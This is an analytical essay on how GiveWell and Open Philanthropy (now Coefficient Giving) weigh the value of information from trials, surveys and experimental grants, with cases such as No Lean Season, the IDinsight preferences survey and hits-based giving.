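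After the 2017 results, GiveWell halved the effect it expected from the programme, which also halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains the calculation. The programme lost its top-charity status in 2018. Brown estimates that GiveWell would otherwise have directed $5 million a year to it, and puts GiveWell's share of the trial's cost at $250,000. If the money moved from 2.5x to 5x, the gain from one year's $5 million would make that $250,000 worth 50x. This overstates the value of funding the trial, because it takes the bad result as given and leaves out what the other funders paid.

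Counting many more years would be a stretch. In early 2019 Evidence Action heard allegations of bribery involving the local partner and ended the partnership. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives the trial result and the loss of the partner as the two reasons for closing. With better trial results, Evidence Action might have looked for a new partner, but the programme would still have been in trouble.

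The information also came too late for the largest grant. Good Ventures gave No Lean Season $11.5 million because it was a top charity, before the 2017 results were in. When they arrived, the programme still had more than two years' funding. GiveWell later had its share of the unspent money moved to Evidence Action's deworming programme, but holding back most of the grant for a year would have been simpler.

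### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

In April 2018 GiveWell recommended $1.2 million for a team at IDinsight that worked on GiveWell's questions. The grant covered part of the New Incentives trial, support for a trial of another charity, a check on how the Against Malaria Foundation monitors its nets, and a survey of what people in poverty value. GiveWell (2018) rated the grant at about 10x overall. It did not model the survey in detail because it thought many of the benefits were hard to quantify.

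IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. To estimate the value of a statistical life, it asked what people would give up for a small reduction in the risk of death. It also asked people to choose between two programmes for their community, one that would save more lives and one that would give out more cash. Brown's slides compare the answers with GiveWell's weights, all in units of value.

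| Averting the death of | GiveWell's weight, 2019 | Survey, value of a statistical life | Survey, community choices | GiveWell's weight, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child under five | 47 | 143 | 318 | 100 |
| A person aged five or older | 85 | 118 | 167 | 100 |

GiveWell moved its weights towards the survey's results but did not adopt its numbers. Both survey methods produced higher values for young children than for older people, the reverse of GiveWell's 2019 ranking, and GiveWell settled on equal weights. It had some reason to be cautious, because the two methods' values for young children differ by more than a factor of two. Many respondents also chose to save more lives no matter how much cash the alternative offered, so their answers set no upper limit on the value of a life.

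The change favoured health programmes over those that raise incomes, and it affected far more money than a trial of one charity could. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* also credits the survey with moving funds towards charities that save young children. IDinsight is describing its own work, but the weights support its claim. GiveWell's usual formula would have been hard to apply to this project, because the formula measures gains in units of value and the survey changed what those units represent.

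The grant page listed a survey of vitamin A deficiency as the alternative to expanding the preferences work. GiveWell had modelled the survey's cost-effectiveness, at about 14x. New data later showed less deficiency in Nigeria than GiveWell had assumed, and more children getting supplements without the campaigns GiveWell funded. GiveWell cut its estimate for a $7.5 million grant it had made in 2021 to Helen Keller International in Nigeria from 24x to between 2x and 11x, depending on the state. A deficiency survey that included Nigeria might have revealed the overestimate before GiveWell made the grant.

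### Research that left grants as they were

Brown's slides present New Incentives, No Lean Season and the preferences survey as examples of research that influenced philanthropy. All three did, but other projects had much less effect.

The second trial in the 2018 grant never took place. It was to test Charity Science Health, which sent parents in India text messages when their children's vaccinations were due. In 2018 GiveWell gave the charity a 30% chance of reaching 5x after a trial. By May 2019 GiveWell estimated it at 7x, but GiveWell's top charities could already use large sums about as cost-effectively. The charity was still changing how it enrolled families, its founders had moved on to another project, and GiveWell expected a trial to be costly. GiveWell ended its support with an exit grant of $214,425. Stopping early avoided a trial that would have cost roughly $1.6 million, on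 top of the cost of running the programme.

Charity Science Health later merged with Suvita, another charity promoting vaccination in India, and GiveWell returned to text reminders with a grant to the merged organisation in April 2023. GiveWell now relies on trials that others ran. Its *Short Message Service (SMS) Reminders to Increase Infant Vaccination* draws on 16 of them and estimates that reminders cut the number of unvaccinated children by 15%. Those trials varied so much that GiveWell is unsure how far they apply to any one charity, the question its own trial would have addressed.

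The 2018 round of the No Lean Season trial also came too late to affect the programme. Evidence Action was still collecting the data when it decided to close the programme, so the 12-point effect could no longer inform grants to it. The researchers learned why pilots can fail at scale, which may help other funders.

In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight to look for better ways of asking about preferences. In three rounds of pilots in Kenya and India, IDinsight tried giving people more time to think, checking that they understood the questions and rewarding careful answers. None of these changes was more accurate than the 2019 methods, and IDinsight recommended returning to the 2019 methods for questions about saving lives. The pilots may spare GiveWell the cost of a larger survey with a worse method, but there is no sign so far that they have changed how GiveWell allocates money to programmes.

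A study can also inform a decision it wasn't designed for. GiveWell funded research in Kenya that overlapped with Dispensers for Safe Water, an Evidence Action programme that puts chlorine dispensers beside village water points. The researchers found much less chlorine in use than Evidence Action's monitoring had suggested. GiveWell paid for an independent check, concluded that about a sixth of people were using the dispensers rather than the half it had expected, and decided not to renew the programme's grant. A forecast of the study's value would probably have missed this effect.

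### Recent pilots and surveys

In GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*, recorded in March 2026, its staff discuss three newer projects. One is the GiveDirectly pilots that combine cash with business grants or footbridges, or give cash to the poorest young adults. GiveWell doesn't know whether these versions are practical or how much more good they would do per dollar. It should get a first estimate of both from the pilots, and will then decide whether any version deserves more money. GiveWell estimates ordinary cash transfers at 3x to 4x, so a version would have to do 50% to 100% more good per dollar to reach the 6x bar.

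The second project concerns oral rehydration salts, a cheap and effective treatment for the dehydration that diarrhoea causes. Far fewer children get them than could benefit, and GiveWell wanted to know whether delivering them to people's doors would help. It funded a large RCT in Bauchi, Nigeria, with the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Early results show that 3,000 local distributors reached about 80% of households with young children and that use of the salts rose. GiveWell is considering whether to fund the programme at scale, perhaps through several organisations. Given what happened with No Lean Season, it should give more weight to how much use rose, and to any evidence that the rise would last in a larger programme with less supervision, than to the 80% figure.

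The third is a household survey for Fortify Health, which helps Indian millers add iron to wheat flour to reduce anaemia. GiveWell already supported the charity but was unsure how much of the flour people ate and who in each household ate it. Surveyors asked families in six cities, and GiveWell used the answers when it decided to renew its funding. The survey was worth paying for only if worse results might have led GiveWell to cut or end the grant.

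## How Open Philanthropy weighs learning and risk

GiveWell can compare a trial's result with its forecast because it wrote down what it expected to learn and what it would do next. Open Philanthropy works in areas such as policy reform and basic science, where trials are often impossible. It began with a looser idea called "giving to learn".

### Giving to learn

*Near-Term Grantmaking* (Karnofsky, 2013) described three ways a grant can teach a funder something. A grant can improve the funder's access to an organisation or to well-informed people, as when Good Ventures joined projects run by larger foundations. It can pay for work that produces useful information. Or it can be an experiment, in which the funder bets on its own view of a project and watches what happens.

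His example of paying for information was a $50,000 grant to Millions Saved, a collection of case studies of large successes in global health. The grant was part of a wider effort to find out what philanthropy had achieved. The funder could learn from the case studies without measuring the effect of its own money.

Experiments require more work from the funder. Karnofsky warned that finding out what a project achieved is usually a major undertaking, and that a funder who doesn't commit to it can easily learn nothing. He also wanted follow-up to be proportional to the size of the grant. Small experiments therefore get the least follow-up, which makes them a doubtful way to learn. His best example of an experiment was the money GiveWell had moved to its top charities, which it could track for years.

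One of his rules conflicts with a value of information (VOI) calculation. If access to an organisation was worth a learning grant, he would lean towards making the grant even if he thought he could get the access for free. He considered this good citizenship among funders and grantees. But information the funder would have got anyway adds nothing to the grant's VOI, so goodwill or direct benefit would have to justify the grant.

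A year later, in *The Importance of Committing to Causes*, Karnofsky (2014) wrote that the staff had planned to find out which grants were available in a cause and then decide which to make. But they found that people often don't mention a project, or work out its details, until they see a real chance of funding. A criminal justice team at Pew Charitable Trusts was looking for money, but the staff learned this only after saying they were actively seeking grants to make. Michael Clemens, an economist who studies migration, spoke to the staff early on but proposed projects, including his own work, only after they said they intended to fund the area.

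In these cases the funder learns which options exist, as the coffee drinker would by hearing of a new shop. GiveWell's formula is poorly suited to such discoveries because it starts with a known programme and an estimate of its value. The offer of money has to be credible, but the funder doesn't always have to spend it. Open Philanthropy commissioned a search for projects in malaria control without committing money to any of them, though Karnofsky thought the search would have been impossible without a real prospect of funding.

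### Betting on hits

In a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy said it would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. It compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and another with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so it rated them as equally promising.

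The essay argued that risky grants would often have higher expected value than safe ones. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists can take such risks because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. Ideas with strong evidence and expert support have probably attracted other funders already, so Open Philanthropy did not require either. It accepted that outsiders would sometimes think its staff were overconfident, and that this criticism would sometimes be correct.

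Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the page that replaced the essay in November 2025, keeps the example but is more cautious. Coefficient Giving now suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which it considers a practical reason to favour safer grants. It also expects many grants to do about as well as planned, whereas the essay suggested that much of the best philanthropy would fail.

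The caution is sensible because small probabilities are hard to check. If the risky grant's chance of success is really 5% rather than 10%, it prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe grant. The funder would be slow to discover the mistake, because even twenty straight failures would be only modest evidence of it. The chance that twenty such grants all fail is 12% if each has a 10% chance of success, and 36% if each has a 5% chance.

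### Where risk and information meet

The risky grant would be worth as much as the safe one even if nobody found out whether it had worked. GiveWell, by contrast, valued its eyeglasses trial only for the later decisions it could improve.

The information from a risky grant is more valuable when the funder can repeat what works. Suppose a funder has $11 million, and safe grants prevent 500 deaths per $1 million, or 5,500 in total. A risky approach has a 10% chance of working, and if it works, every $1 million spent on it prevents 5,000 deaths. The funder spends $1 million on the risky approach first, which prevents 500 deaths on average. If it succeeds, the funder spends the other $10 million on it too and prevents 50,000 more deaths. If it fails, the funder spends the $10 million on safe grants and prevents 5,000. The remaining money therefore prevents 0.1 × 50,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 9,500 deaths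 on average. The total is 10,000, which is 4,500 more than if the funder had learned nothing from the first grant.

The gain disappears if the funder can't repeat the success or learns of it too late to redirect the rest of the money. Scientists need to invent a particular vaccine only once, so a funder who backs them successfully learns little about where the next $10 million should go.

Housing reform is closer to the repeatable case, because groups in many cities can campaign for looser zoning rules. One of Open Philanthropy's early housing grants was $275,000 for the education project of Greater Greater Washington, a local policy blog that had been running on less than $25,000 a year. The money helped it hire three full-time staff, including a housing organiser. Open Philanthropy did not expect much effect on policy in the short term. It made the grant partly for the chance of a larger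 effect later, partly to signal its interest to other groups, and partly to learn which kinds of local organising are effective.

It also listed what it wanted to find out, such as whether the blog could mobilise residents, influence land-use policy and attract other funders. Stating these questions made the grant much closer to a usable experiment than one without them. Staff planned to talk to the group every three to six months and evaluate the grant at the end, though they might drop these plans if housing stopped being a priority.

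Housing remained a priority. Coefficient Giving writes that it "doubled down" when early activists proved unexpectedly credible and influential, and it credits the movement with major zoning reforms in California and New York City. Greater Greater Washington received another $148,000 in June 2024, according to Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Housing Policy Reform". The early grants seem to have guided later ones, although the published account doesn't show how much of the later funding Coefficient Giving would have provided anyway.

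### Grants that name learning as a reason

The farm animal welfare team makes a small number of "experimental" grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the team limits these grants to $300,000 and two years and won't renew them. It asks for no budget and checks in once, whereas for standard grants it requires a budget and aims to check in every six months.

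Open Philanthropy gave Humane Society International a $200,000 experimental grant to help egg producers in Mexico move to cage-free systems and to support companies' cage-free pledges there. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy explains only that it makes experimental grants, with less vetting, "to learn more about new approaches and strategies". It doesn't state the obvious question, which is whether helping producers leads companies to keep more of their pledges.

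Open Philanthropy's *Harvard Animal Law & Policy Clinic* gives the same reason for a $350,000 grant in June 2024. The clinic was to develop a pilot report comparing countries' legal protections for farm animals. The pilot could show whether such a comparison is practical and whether anyone uses it. The grant exceeds the $300,000 limit, so the limit is either newer than the grant or flexible.

Light vetting makes sense when investigating an idea costs nearly as much as trying it. Open Philanthropy gave Animal Outlook $50,000 to train organisations outside the United States to investigate farms, and a long inquiry could have cost a good part of that in staff time. But a single check-in may reveal little, and the ban on renewals means the result can't inform the most obvious decision, whether to renew the grant. The result is valuable only if it could affect whether the team later makes a standard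 grant or supports the same approach elsewhere.

Research grants are more clearly connected to later decisions. Open Philanthropy made four grants totalling $3.25 million to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to study ways of improving farm animal welfare. It expected the findings to help it and other funders choose what to support. There is some evidence that funders use such research. A grant page copied in Longterm Wiki's *Welfare Footprint Project* says that research on cage-free reforms, done under an earlier contract, "helped to inform" Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, though it doesn't name a grant that changed.

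The science team had an even more specific question. Open Philanthropy gave a second chance to applicants to a US National Institutes of Health programme for high-risk research. Staff wanted to see what the applicants were proposing and what to expect if Open Philanthropy ran a similar call. The answer could affect whether it ran one.

None of these grant pages includes a figure for the value of information. According to the page for Greater Greater Washington, the staff attempted no formal cost-effectiveness analysis. Open Philanthropy's *Learning, Experimentation, and Exploration* category lists 38 grants worth more than $67 million. Some of that money went to work that GiveWell assessed, but GiveWell produced the figures for that work.

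Learning was also a secondary consideration for most grants. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner wrote that a good chance to learn made a grant more attractive, but the staff generally weighed it "much less heavily" than a strong grantee or an important gap in a field. In 2013, Karnofsky had made learning a main consideration in the early grants. The shift is reasonable because information is most valuable before a funder chooses its causes, when it can still guide all later spending.

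### What outsiders can see

Outsiders see only part of the reasoning behind these grants. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. The reasons for its grants had become harder to explain. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about risks from advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline of the case. General readers offered few useful criticisms, and publishing a grantee's plans could help its political opponents. Other staff had also taken over the public write-ups, so programme officers no longer needed them as a record of their own thinking.

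The next month, Open Philanthropy (2016) published a short page on a $1 million grant to Humane Society International for campaigns against battery cages. It referred readers to an earlier post on the strategy and said it didn't plan to write more about the grant.

Karnofsky thought general explanations of Open Philanthropy's approach would provide nearly all the benefits of openness. Those explanations can show why it chose a cause, but not what it hoped to learn from a particular grant, which results would have changed its plans, or whether its plans did change. Open Philanthropy has published no figures for the value of information, but staff may have estimated it in internal documents. Toner said learning counted for little, which suggests that such estimates were rare.

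### Whether research would teach more

Giving a charity $20 million instead of $15 million usually teaches a funder little more, because most of what there is to learn comes from the first $15 million. The other $5 million could pay for surveys, replications of important studies or expert reports. Some early critics thought Open Philanthropy undervalued information because it mostly funded direct work. Karnofsky replied that its grantmaking was a research project to identify the best causes. Commissioned studies could take years, and managing them would use staff time, which was scarcer than money. Offering grants showed much sooner what a cause had to offer.

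His reply is convincing for the first grants in a new cause, which can uncover projects that no survey would find. It is less convincing for large grants, because smaller ones would often reveal the same things. The case for research has also become stronger as the budget has grown. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. A $3 million study would pay for itself if it made $30 million of those grants 10% more effective. The support for Rethink Priorities shows that the funder now pays for this kind of information too.

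### Counting the hits

Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, raised a more basic doubt. If a funder can't pick out the best risky projects, hits-based giving amounts to random giving, and the average project may do less good than GiveWell's top charities. Famous successes don't resolve this doubt, because people don't tell stories about the failures. Hurford proposed taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and dividing the good their hits did by their total spending. He offered $1,500 for an answer, and later $2,000. In August 2017 he reported that the project wasn't feasible in that form, because most foundations had no public digital grant records and existing records typically began after 2000.

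The 2016 essay partly anticipated this objection, arguing that donors like McCormick would have been on any short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields, so its examples didn't come from a huge pool. But each donor may have made many other grants, and their cost counts too. Coefficient Giving also argues that one success on the scale of the Green Revolution would make up for many failures. That is true, but a funder can't assume its own grants will include one.

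Besides housing, Coefficient Giving lists two hits of its own. It began funding David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. It also paid for campaigns that won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies. It has had disappointments too. Research on gene drives to fight malaria has advanced but has not yet saved lives, most of the pandemic-preparedness spending its grantees argued for was never approved, and many science projects finished without moving their fields forward.

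These examples are useful, but they don't show how often the organisation's grants succeed. It has investigated more than 5,000 grants since 2012, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, and it doesn't compare the value of its hits with the cost of everything else.

It is also hard to know how much credit a funder deserves. In an earlier account, Open Philanthropy wrote that about $3 million of its grants primarily funded campaigns whose pledges would cover about 225 million hens in the United States. If the grants caused all the pledges and the companies keep them, the cost was little more than a cent per hen. But Open Philanthropy added that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before its funding, in which case the grants achieved little.

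Open Philanthropy's forecasts offer a more systematic check. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions that staff had made about grants, 743 of which they had scored as true or false. The average squared error, where lower is better, was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.30 for GiveWell's forecasts about New Incentives. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Events that staff gave a chance of 10% or less happened 12% of the time, twice the average forecast of 6%. Staff therefore didn't generally overestimate the chances of unlikely events, though those events weren't necessarily successes.

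The staff who made the predictions usually scored them too, and about 45% of those that had come due had not been judged true or false. Almost half the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and many were about whether a grantee would hire staff, win a renewal, or the like. They show that staff have some idea how their grantees will perform, but not whether very large successes are common enough to make up for the failures, because those successes may take decades to appear.

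Coefficient Giving could try a version of Hurford's test on its own records. It could add up all its spending on housing or cage-free campaigns, including grants to groups that achieved nothing, and publish a range for how much of the change would have happened without that money.
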